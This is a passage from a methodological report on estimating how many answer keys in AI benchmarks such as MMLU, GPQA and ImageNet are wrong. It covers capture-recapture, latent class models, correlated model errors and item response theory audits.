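*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of cross-references in a computer-checked proof, notes that software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. Each inspector's list counts as one catch.

For MMLU, the experts' corrections are the first catch and the models' confirmed flags are the second:

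| | Models unanimously rejected the key | They did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux corrected the key | 34 | 51 | 85 |
| MMLU-Redux did not | 29 | about 43 (estimated) | about 72 |
| Total | 63 | about 94 | about 158 |

The formula gives 85 × 63 / 34, or about 158 wrong keys, which is 2.9% of the 5,406 questions. The two searches together found 114 of them. Chapman's variant, which corrects for small-sample bias, gives 156, with a 95% interval of about 130 to 183. That interval accounts only for chance variation in the overlap, and not for the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong, which is a bigger worry.

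The calculation assumes that both searches covered the same questions, which is uncertain. EconoTimes describes the 35 questions that Yue and Vance examined as not covered by MMLU-Redux. This could mean that MMLU-Redux's experts had judged those keys correct, or that they had never reviewed the questions. The first seems more likely, because Yue and Vance probably took most or all of their questions from MMLU-Redux. Their set included 85 of the 107 wrong keys in MMLU-Redux, whereas a random draw of 5,406 questions from all of MMLU would include only about 41.

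If its experts did review all 5,406, they caught only 34 of the 63 errors that the models exposed, a recall of 54%. To test their reviewers, Gema and colleagues had three people label the same questions in five subjects. Their agreement on which questions were faulty, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic. But reviewers who all overlook the same wrong key still agree, so high agreement does not rule out low recall. Reviewers who miss nearly half the errors in exam questions they can look up may well miss as large a share in GPQA Diamond.

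If the experts never reviewed the 35 questions, the 29 new errors can't be used to measure the experts' recall. The estimate of 158 errors could still hold. The models caught 40% of the known errors, and if they caught the same share in the unreviewed questions, the 63 errors they caught imply a total of about 63 / 0.40, or 158. If unanimity works better or worse on the unreviewed questions, that estimate fails, and the only firm number is the 114 errors already found, or 2.1%.

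The other main assumption is that an error found by the first search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is probably false, because some wrong keys are obvious and others are subtle. Suppose a benchmark has 100 obvious errors, of which each search finds 60%, and 100 subtle ones, of which each finds 10%. Each search then finds 70 errors. Both find 36 of the same obvious errors and one of the same subtle ones, so the estimate is 70 × 70 / 37, or about 132, when the true number is 200. The overlap consists almost entirely of obvious errors, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are. The estimate also leaves out errors that neither search could find.

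MMLU's wrong keys seem to vary in this way. Anyone can spot the error in a key that marks "pandemic" wrong, but both searches may miss a key that repeats a widespread mistake, because the experts consulted online sources and the models learned from much of the same material. The models may also have seen MMLU-Redux's published corrections in training, which would make them more likely to reject the same keys the experts did. Both effects enlarge the overlap and make the estimate of 158 too low.

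False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016), which applies a related method from ecology to errors in databases, assumes that workers sometimes miss an error but never mark a clean record as wrong. MMLU-Redux's experts may have marked some correct items as wrong. If 15 of the 51 corrections that the models did not unanimously support were mistakes, the first list would shrink to 70 real errors, unanimity's recall would rise to 49%, and the estimated total would fall to about 130. Treating 158 as a lower bound therefore requires some confidence in the experts' corrections, as well as a belief that the searches tend to find the same errors.

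The 2.9% also covers only wrong keys. If the questions did come from MMLU-Redux, the 29 new errors raise its overall share of faulty questions from 5.9% to 6.4%, and adding the estimated undiscovered errors would raise it to about 7.2%. These percentages are simple averages over a sample that gives every subject equal weight. Half of the wrong keys in MMLU-Redux are in virology and college chemistry, which are small subjects, so the share of wrong keys in MMLU as a whole is probably below 2.9%.

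Experts can measure what a search has missed more directly by checking a random sample of the items it did not flag. Northcutt and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Using an algorithm and crowd workers, they had estimated its error rate at 6%. Experts then checked images the algorithm had not flagged and found about 16% mislabelled. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, this added about 14 percentage points and raised the estimate to around 20%.

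*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) applied the same check to four AI systems that searched company filings for debt limits. When all four reported a limit, other AI models that read the full filings confirmed it in 138 of 140 cases. Those models also found limits in 16 of 220 filings where all four systems had reported none. As with MMLU, the unanimous flags were nearly always right but missed a good deal. The study estimates that all four systems miss about one in eight of the filings that contain a limit.

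An evaluator can also start from a random sample of the whole benchmark. *SALUS* (2026), which presents a system for auditing database-query benchmarks, sampled 200 of the 1,534 tasks in the BIRD benchmark's development set. Manual review found 68 faulty tasks, an error rate of 34%. The paper then used the same sample to measure the precision and recall of an automatic detector. Careful human review of a sample can still miss errors. An earlier sample from a set of scanned documents gave an estimated error rate of 8.1%, but *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed every training document and found a rate of 8.97%. One possible reason for the difference is that reviewers notice some errors only after seeing many similar documents.

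For MMLU, this kind of check would need a fairly large sample. If about 43 wrong keys remain among the 5,292 questions that neither search has faulted, a random sample of 500 would contain about four. If experts found twelve instead, the estimated total would rise to about 240.

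## Latent class models: inferring error rates from agreement alone

Capture-recapture assumes that every entry on both lists is a real error, but a latent class model doesn't. It takes verdicts from three or more reviewers, without assuming that any of them is always right, and estimates the error rate together with each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. The "latent class" is whether an item is faulty or sound, which nobody observes directly.

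The method comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of people who record details about patients when the true details are unavailable. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) considered how to judge a new diagnostic test against a standard test that also makes mistakes. Someone auditing an expert-written benchmark has much the same problem, because the answer key is the standard and some of it is wrong.

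### From verdicts to error rates

Suppose that reviewer j flags a faulty item with probability Se_j and passes a sound item with probability Sp_j. For item i, let A_i be the probability of the reviewers' verdicts if the item is faulty, and let B_i be the probability of the same verdicts if it is sound. Each is a product with one factor per reviewer. If the first two of three reviewers flag an item and the third passes it, then

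A_i = Se₁·Se₂·(1 − Se₃) and B_i = (1 − Sp₁)·(1 − Sp₂)·Sp₃

Nobody knows which class the item belongs to, so the probability of its verdicts is an average of the two, weighted by the error rate e. The likelihood of the whole set of verdicts is the product over all items:

L = ∏ [e·A_i + (1 − e)·B_i]

The estimates are the values of e, Se_j and Sp_j that maximize L. Multiplying one factor per reviewer is valid only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated once the item's true class is fixed. This assumption, called conditional independence, causes most of the method's problems.

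Dawid and Skene maximised the likelihood with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which they describe as "slow but sure". It starts from a rough guess at the error rates and alternates between two steps. The expectation step works out how likely each item is to be faulty, given the current guess:

q_i = e·A_i / [e·A_i + (1 − e)·B_i]

The maximisation step then treats these probabilities as fractions of items, so an item with q_i = 0.86 counts as 0.86 of a faulty item and 0.14 of a sound one. The new e is the average of the q_i. The new Se_j is the share of the faulty fractions that reviewer j flagged, and the new Sp_j is the share of the sound fractions that reviewer j passed. Repeating the two steps never lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum that is not the best solution overall.

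### An example by hand

Suppose three reviewers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 10% of the items in a large benchmark are faulty. Each reviewer flags 12.5% of the items (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05). Any two of them both flag 6.6%, and all three flag 5.1%. The auditor sees only these rates and has to infer the 10% from them.

A natural first guess is that an item is faulty if at least two reviewers flag it. The table shows how EM updates this guess.

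| Step | Error rate e | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9.6% | 84.5% | 95.2% |
| After round 1 | 9.5% | 82.1% | 94.8% |
| After round 2 | 9.7% | 81.4% | 94.9% |
| After round 3 | 9.7% | 81.0% | 94.9% |
| Final estimate | 10.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% |

The majority vote gives nearly the right value of e, but only because its errors happen to offset each other. It misses about a tenth of the faulty items and wrongly flags enough sound ones to make up for most of those misses. It also overstates the reviewers' sensitivity, because it measures their votes against a result that those same votes decided.

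With three reviewers there is also an exact solution, which shows where the information comes from. Let p be the share of items that one reviewer flags, p₂ the share that a given pair both flag and p₃ the share that all three flag. The covariance of a pair, c, measures how much more often two reviewers flag the same item than they would by chance. The third central moment, t, does something similar for all three after allowing for the pairs:

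c = p₂ − p² = 0.06625 − 0.015625 = 0.050625

t = p₃ − 3·p·p₂ + 2p³ = 0.030375

If the model is right, and J stands for Se + Sp − 1, then c = e(1 − e)·J² and t = e(1 − e)(1 − 2e)·J³. Dividing t² by c³ removes J:

t²/c³ = (1 − 2e)² / [e(1 − e)]

The left side is 7.11. Since (1 − 2e)² equals 1 − 4e(1 − e), we get e(1 − e) = 1/(7.11 + 4) = 0.09, so e is either 10% or 90%. Taking e = 10% gives J = 0.75, which in turn gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

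Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived the general version for three raters with different error rates. (Their printed formula for the prevalence has a plus sign where the derivation needs a minus.) They point out that, oddly, how often each rater flags items has no direct effect on the estimate of e, and they could not give an intuitive reason for this. The estimate depends only on how the three-way overlap compares with the pairwise overlaps, which is a fairly subtle feature of the data.

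### Why three reviewers, and why better than chance

Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of these patterns add up to one, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: e and two rates for each reviewer. With two reviewers, there are only three independent shares for five unknowns.

The problem remains even if we assume that the two reviewers are equally good. If each flags 12.5% of items and both flag the same 6.6%, any error rate from 6.2% to 23.6% fits the data exactly. The rate is 6.2% if the reviewers catch every fault but raise some false alarms, and 23.6% if they raise no false alarms but miss almost half of the faults.

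Hui and Walter needed only two tests because they applied them in two populations where the disease was not equally common. Each population gives three numbers, for a total of six. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences. They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated prevalences were 2.7% and 71.7%. The tests missed an estimated 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that earlier researchers had measured in 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed disease.

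An auditor could do the same with two reviewers and two subjects, one with many faulty items and one with few. The method's weak point is that it assumes each reviewer is equally accurate in both subjects. For example, reviewers might find wrong answer keys easier to spot in MMLU's simple virology questions than in its professional law questions.

The other solution in the worked example, e = 90%, is a mirror image of the first. Nine items in ten are faulty, and the reviewers flag 5% of the faulty items and 80% of the sound ones, which would produce exactly the same verdicts. To rule this out, the auditor has to assume that reviewers do better than chance, meaning that they flag faulty items more often than sound ones (Se + Sp > 1). This assumption is usually safe for experts, but less so for a panel of weak models on very hard questions.

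### Treating the answer key as one more rater

In a model with two classes, faulty and sound, the answer key doesn't help, because it is equivalent to a reviewer who passes every item and so provides no information. The key becomes useful if the latent classes are the possible correct answers, such as A, B, C and D. Experts then answer the questions without seeing the key, and the model treats the key as another rater of unknown accuracy. The key's error rate as a rater is the share of items with a wrong key.

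Dawid and Skene's model gives every rater a table with the probability of each reported answer for each true answer. For multiple-choice questions, where the letters mean nothing, a simpler version will do. Rater j is right with probability a_j and otherwise picks one of the other K − 1 options at random. Define

u_j = (K·a_j − 1) / (K − 1)

so that u is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a blind guesser. If two raters agree on a share r of items, then (K·r − 1)/(K − 1) equals the product of their two values of u. Call this quantity g. With two experts and the key there are three such products, and

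u_key² = g_key,1 · g_key,2 / g_1,2

Suppose that two experts each match the key on 85.7% of four-option items and match each other on 81.3%. The adjusted agreements are 0.809 with the key and 0.751 between the experts. This makes u_key 0.933, so the key is right on 95% of the items. The same method estimates that each expert is right on 90%, without assuming that the key is more accurate.

The estimate is imprecise on small benchmarks. With 198 items, the agreement between the experts has a standard error of 2.8 points, and raising or lowering the agreement by that much changes the estimated rate of key errors to 6.7% or 3.2%. The auditor also can't use the method on GPQA Diamond with the original validators' answers, because the questions were selected partly for those answers' agreement with the key. The auditor would need either the full set of questions from before that selection or new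 experts.

A more basic difficulty is that the model assumes every item has exactly one correct answer, so when experts split over an ambiguous item, it counts some of them as mistaken. Pepe and Janes raise a similar objection in medicine, where researchers sometimes estimate how accurately a test detects a disease that nobody has clearly defined. The two-class model avoids this assumption, but an auditor who uses it still needs to say what counts as ambiguous before the estimate means much.

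### Faults that no reviewer can see

Suppose that, in the example with three reviewers, another 5% of the items are faulty in a way that none of the reviewers can detect, perhaps because the answer key repeats a misconception that is standard in the field. Each reviewer flags these items with probability 5%, the same as for sound items.

The verdicts don't change. The reviewers still flag 12.5%, 6.6% and 5.1% of the items, and the model still estimates an error rate of 10%, although the true rate is 15%. It also still estimates a sensitivity of 80%, but the true sensitivity is 55%, because the reviewers catch 80% of the visible faults and only 5% of the hidden ones.

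| Reviewers who flag the item | Share of items | Chance that it is faulty, as estimated | True chance with hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Two | 4.5% | 85.7% | 86.5% |
| One | 13.1% | 7.3% | 12.5% |
| None | 77.2% | 0.1% | 5.7% |

Nearly all of the hidden faults are among the items that nobody flagged. Conditional independence fails here because some faults are hidden and others are not. A fault that one reviewer misses is more likely to be hidden, so the other reviewers are more likely to miss it too.

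Recruiting more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help. Ten of them would produce verdicts that fit the model perfectly with e at 10%, and no statistical test on those verdicts could detect the error. The estimate can also be too high. If half of the items that draw most of the flags are sound and only look wrong, say because they use unfamiliar notation, the estimate would again be 10% but the true rate would be 5%. The model separates items into two groups that reviewers treat differently, and the auditor decides to call one of them "faulty".

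Faults that are merely hard to spot also distort the estimates. Suppose that 10% of items are faulty, and that each reviewer has a 95% chance of catching any given fault in one half of these items but only a 40% chance in the other half. With specificity still at 95%, the three-reviewer formula gives an error rate of 6.8% instead of 10%, and a sensitivity of 88% instead of the true average of 67.5%. The same problem made the capture-recapture estimate for MMLU too low, and adding a third reviewer doesn't fix it.

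### What happened with hearing tests

Biostatisticians have argued about dependent errors for decades and, unlike benchmark auditors, can sometimes check their estimates against the truth. Pepe and Janes fitted the standard model to three hearing tests given to 666 people whose actual hearing status was known. The model estimated that 54% had a hearing impairment, but the true figure was 42%.

The model also overestimated the tests' sensitivities, at 84%, 76% and 90% when they were really 66%, 63% and 75%. It gave each of the 207 people who tested positive on all three tests a 99% chance of being impaired, but only 63% of them were. It gave each of the 162 who tested negative on all three a chance of less than 1%, but 23% were impaired. The tests tended to be wrong about the same people, and the model counted the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy.

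With only three tests, the data can't show this, because fitting the model uses all seven available numbers and leaves none to check it against. Pepe and Janes therefore "caution strongly" against the method when only three tests are available. The journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), is a little milder. In it, they ask researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence carefully, using what they know about the disease and how the tests work.

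The obvious remedy is to add correlations to the model, which requires at least four raters. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes the two most common ways to do this. One adds terms that make particular combinations of results more likely. The other gives each patient an unobserved trait, such as the severity of the disease, that affects all the tests. For a benchmark, the corresponding trait would be how obvious a fault is.

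But Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that choosing the wrong form of dependence also biases the estimates. They showed too that with few tests, models with different forms can fit the data about equally well and still give different error rates. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that the forms are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. Few benchmark audits could afford more than ten experts per item.

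Two studies are less pessimistic. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors and argues that independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence biases the results but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect. The comparison is relevant to benchmarks because reporting a raw score means treating the answer key as perfect.

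It helps to choose raters who are unlikely to fail in the same way. Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example used two skin tests, which hardly have unrelated bases. For a physics question, the equivalent might be a numerical simulation, an expert who solves the problem from scratch and another who looks for the original source. Three experts from the same subfield would probably share more blind spots.

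The best-supported remedy is to learn the truth for some of the cases. According to *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found that gold-standard results for even a small percentage of cases made their estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. For expert-written questions, it is hard to find anyone who can supply a gold standard. A longer review with access to the sources and the other reviewers' arguments might come close, but it can't reveal a fault that the whole field would overlook.

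### Whether AI models make independent mistakes

Using a panel of AI models as the raters is much cheaper than using experts, but the models share a good deal of training data, and there is strong evidence that their errors are not independent.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used 71 models' answers to the full MMLU test set to measure how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong according to the answer key. On average, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options. For 349 open models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

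Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate pairs gave the same wrong answer more often, even when the models came from different companies. In the MMLU data, a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement, while having the same developer added only about 2.2 points. A panel of strong models will make fewer mistakes in total, but the models will share a larger fraction of them. "Strong" here means strong in 2024. The most accurate model listed in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 87.6%.

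Kim and colleagues treated the published key as correct, so some of the agreement they measured on wrong answers comes from questions where the key is wrong and both models are right. Suppose the key marks two models wrong together on 10% of questions, and they choose the same option on 70% of those. If 3% of all the keys are wrong and both models answer those questions correctly, removing them leaves real joint mistakes on 7% of all questions, and the models choose the same option on 4% of all questions. Their agreement on real joint mistakes is then 57%, still far above 33%. But wrong keys may explain part of the trend with accuracy, since they account for a larger share of a good model's apparent mistakes than of a weak one's.

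In an extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Stanford AIMS Lab lists both at 77.99% accuracy. An auditor who treated them as two independent raters would effectively be counting the same rater twice.

Smaller and more recent models show the same pattern on questions about images. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the figure fell to 26% or 27%. On 134 questions, all the readable answers agreed on an option that the key marked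 wrong. Because the models err together so often, Degtiarev and colleagues call these questions candidates for human review and don't count them as errors.

The overlap varies a lot between questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, on the questions that all 37 models missed, the share choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread roughly evenly from 23%, the level expected from random choice, to 100%. A single correlation for the whole benchmark would describe the overlap poorly.

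When two models make the same mistakes, an audit can overestimate the rate of key errors. In the earlier example, the key is right on 95% of items and the two experts are each right on 90%. If two models with the same accuracy replace the experts and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of items. If both are instead wrong on 5%, and choose the same wrong option in 70% of those cases, their agreement with each other rises from 81.3% to 88.5%. If their agreement with the key stays at 85.7%, the formula puts the rate of key errors at 9.1%, when it is really 5%. If the models had memorised the key, including its mistakes, the formula would underestimate the rate instead.

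Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers to each medical question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On the expert-level questions of MedXpertQA, all eight answers agreed 29% of the time, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers differed from the answer key. On the easier MedQA, the model was unanimous on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those answers differed from the key.

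The MedXpertQA test was very different from the MMLU one, which may explain why the unanimous dissent of twelve models was almost always right on MMLU. The MMLU panel consisted of separate models answering questions that were mostly easy for them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MedXpertQA was close to guessing, and eight samples from one model mainly show how consistent that model is. Some of the 79% may be errors in MedXpertQA's key, but answers from a model that does little better than chance are not good evidence of that. Unanimity is informative only to the extent that the raters are competent and independent, and the votes alone don't show whether they are.

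### Newer versions and what they assume

Researchers have recently adapted latent class models to AI models used as raters. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) study repeated judgements by a single model. They asked seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, and collected ten judgements per item under each of three prompts.

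If ρ is the correlation between two judgements of the same item, then N judgements are worth

N / [1 + (N − 1)·ρ]

independent ones. On the half of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.1 and 1.8. Collecting more of them hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. The standard latent class model did badly on these data. Its 95% intervals for the rate at which models accepted wrong answers missed the value based on human labels in all 42 settings, and it underestimated the total error rate in all 42.

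Zhang and Martinez fix this by adding one parameter for ρ, which lets items within a class differ in how readily the model accepts them. Their 95% intervals then contained the true value about 90% of the time on the balanced half. Their method needs at least five judgements per item and assumes that ρ is the same for right and wrong answers. The rater must still be better than chance. The extra parameter also doesn't help detect faulty items that the model judges exactly as it judges sound ones.

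*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplified version of Dawid and Skene's model to combine the answers of nine small models without an answer key. EM estimates a single accuracy for each small model from the pattern of agreement. On 1,560 questions, the combination scored 76.9%, two points above the best single model and about the same as a version that learned its weights from the correct answers. This is good evidence that agreement can show which raters to trust, but weaker evidence about absolute error rates, because the estimated accuracies can be in the right order and still all be too high.

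They also prove that with three or more options, the raters need not be better than chance, as long as at least three of them differ from chance. Wrong answers scatter over several options instead of agreeing on one as right answers do, so the mirror-image solution no longer fits. In the example with the key, the mirror image of an expert with 90% accuracy would need an accuracy of −40%. The proof assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, but Kim and colleagues and Degtiarev and colleagues found that they are not. Rozza and colleagues also tried a version in which a group of models can tend toward the same wrong answer, but kept the independent model as their default.

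If reviewers grade items on a scale, for example from 1 for clearly broken to 5 for clearly sound, Dawid and Skene's model would need a table of 25 probabilities for each reviewer. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, offers a version that needs fewer items, which is useful when a benchmark has only a few hundred. It borrows from item response theory and uses the order of the grades, so the number of parameters grows only in proportion to the number of grades. But it also assumes that reviewers' grades are independent once an item's quality is fixed. It ranks items by quality, so the auditor would still have to decide how low a grade makes an item faulty.

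Adding some trusted labels makes more difference than any of these refinements. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 20, 50 or 100 labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones to estimate the accuracy of several classifiers. Their method models the classifiers' scores jointly, so it doesn't have to assume that they make mistakes independently. It cut the estimation error to about a fifth of that from the labelled examples alone, and did better than Dawid and Skene's model and the other alternatives.

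The method requires the labelled examples to be correctly labelled and to come from the same distribution as the rest. The data included hospital records, online comments and news articles, for which people can obtain reliable labels. In the example with hidden faults, a random sample of 100 labelled items would contain about five of the faults that the three reviewers missed. This would be enough to show that the 10% estimate is probably too low, but only if the people who labelled the sample could spot those faults.

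## Patterns of model failure: flagging suspect items and cleaning old benchmarks

Latent class models use only the agreement between raters, but evaluators can usually also see how well each model does on the whole benchmark. If weak models match the answer key on a question more often than strong ones do, the key may well be wrong. Researchers have used this idea to search more than a dozen benchmarks for faulty items. The search produces a list of suspect items, and estimating an error rate from it requires checking some items that are not on the list.

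### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Statisticians developed item response theory for human exams. Its standard formula gives the probability that a test taker of ability θ answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Its discrimination, a, measures how steeply the chance rises around that point. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so by convention abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If b = 0 and a = 1, a model one standard deviation above average answers correctly 73% of the time, and a model one below average, 27%. With a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so the item separates these models much better.

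A fitting program estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations from the same table of right and wrong answers by searching for the values that make that table most probable.

Multiple-choice questions need a lower limit, c, because even a hopeless model sometimes guesses correctly. A fourth parameter, d, sets an upper limit, which is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key:

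P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a sound item, d should be close to 1. To see what a wrong key does, take a four-option question and models that either know the answer or guess blindly:

| Chance that the model knows the answer | Marked correct if the key is right | Marked correct if the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 70% | 10% |
| 95% | 96% | 1% |

The curve slopes down when the answer key is wrong, because a model that knows the answer never picks the keyed option. If two options are equally defensible, the curve will probably level off somewhere in the middle.

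A sound item can also produce a downward slope. Weak models may guess at random and be right a quarter of the time, while partial knowledge leads stronger ones to choose a tempting wrong option. Question writers often try to include such options, and a reviewer can't tell from the models' answers alone whether an item has a well-designed misleading option or a wrong answer key.

### A search through seven benchmarks

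Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the company Writer ran the largest search of this kind, in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three are question sets, namely GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of the mathematics collections MATH and GSM8K. The other four, which supply most of the items, test whether a model can pick the best of several responses to a request.

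They first estimated each model's ability from the items that behaved normally. With the abilities fixed, they fitted each item twice, once with d = 1, which forces the curve to rise toward certainty as ability increases, and once with d = 0, which forces it to fall toward zero. They flagged an item if the falling curve fitted better. Estimating d directly worked less well because the fit could settle on a misleading value. One mislabelled item came out at d = 0.73, which doesn't look very suspicious, even though the falling curve fitted it better.

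The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 items in the fit, or about 5%. To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 judge each item after reading other models' arguments for and against the answer key. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled.

The curve fitting improved only slightly on simply ranking items by how often the ten strongest models missed them, which gave a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.4, itself a strong model, supplied the verdicts, so part of the 95% could reflect mistakes that strong models share. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 models left the ranking almost unchanged, but that doesn't rule out shared mistakes. The two researchers also read the most strongly flagged items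 and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed the answer key when "subjective" would have been a better verdict.

The flags covered 32% of the items in one set of chat responses but under 1% of the mathematics questions. In that chat set, the benchmark's builders had paired a very short "good" response with a detailed "bad" one containing a planted mistake, and the short response was often too short to be useful. Other faults came from older benchmarks. For example, one question is about the distance a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path. The right answer is 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro's key has 198.7, and a later benchmark copied the wrong answer.

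Six of the 165 GPQA questions were flagged, and the paper counts all six as false alarms because it assumes GPQA's answer key is right. One asks which of four genomics pitfalls are the most common sources of errors that are hard to spot. The key lists two, and the most popular rival answer lists three. Which answer is right looks like a matter of opinion, so some of the six may really be faulty.

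The match rate, m, can vary between models, so two models can have quite different ceilings on the same benchmark. One of the models, a reward model (a model trained to score responses), agreed with the key on 78% of the flagged items in the response-picking benchmarks, while its peers agreed on 38%. It may have seen the faulty labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

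### Correlations between items

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, started from the common practice of reporting a model's average score. If the average contains all of the benchmark's information about a model's ability, every item must follow the first formula above with the same discrimination. A model that gets one item right should then be more likely to get any other item right, so no two items should be negatively correlated.

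They turned this into three warning signs:

- The tetrachoric correlation treats each right or wrong answer as a continuous quantity that either passed a threshold or didn't, and estimates how strongly the quantities behind two items are correlated. An item is suspect if its average correlation with all the others is low.
- The scalability coefficient compares an item's total covariance with the other items to the variation expected by chance.
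- The item-total correlation compares success on one item with the model's total score.

The team applied the method to nine benchmarks, with between 40 and 91 models on each, and had people review the 50 items with the worst tetrachoric correlations. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, and a native speaker reviewed a Thai exam. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 items were faulty, which is the 84% in the paper's summary, and the other eight had lower figures. If 9% of a benchmark's items were faulty, a random sample of 50 would contain only four or five.

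The method's main weakness is that it assumes a single ability. If a sound question needs a skill that otherwise weak models have, it can correlate negatively with the other questions and look faulty. The three signs also flag different questions, and none of them flagged all the known faults in GSM8K.

Both methods need many models. The precision of Land and Bikel's method in the top 100 fell from 98% with the full panel to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Since models tend to make the same mistakes, a large panel from a few developers would be less useful than its size suggests.

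### Items that every model fails

Some benchmark builders instead keep the items that models get wrong, to make the test harder. This also keeps items whose answer keys are wrong, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect using 50,000 ImageNet photographs that other researchers had relabelled by hand. According to one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong.

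A single older classifier missed about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those were mislabelled. All 66 classifiers in the main analysis missed the same 1,892 images, and 61% of those were mislabelled. In a second relabelling, the figure was 69%. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, the mislabelled share rose by a factor of about 1.4.

The strictest filter still failed to flag most of the errors. It kept the 3.8% of images that every classifier missed, and 61% of those had wrong labels, which is 2.3% of the whole set. Since 11.1% of all labels were wrong, the filter caught only about a fifth of them.

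Published benchmarks show the effect too. ImageNet-Hard kept images that one model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, and about half of its images come from ImageNet. Guo found that 32% of that half had no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also kept images that a classifier failed, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects. One annotator reviewed 200 of these images, could not decide on 60, and found wrong labels on 10% of the rest, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The undecided images make this figure rough, but it suggests that human selection after the filter can remove many of the wrongly labeled images.

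Correcting ImageNet-Hard's labels barely changed the best model's score, which rose from 64.3% to 65.3% on the images that contained a recognisable ImageNet object. Almost as many answers lost credit as gained it. The model gained credit for 26% of the answers originally marked wrong and lost it for 13% of those originally marked right, in which it had named objects that weren't in the picture.

How suspicious should we be of an item that every model fails? It depends on the benchmark:

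| Items | Models that all failed | Number of items | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 66 | 1,892 | 61% |
| Questions about images, from 18 benchmarks | 12 | 695 | 27.8% |
| Land and Bikel's seven benchmarks | 108 | 27 | 100% |

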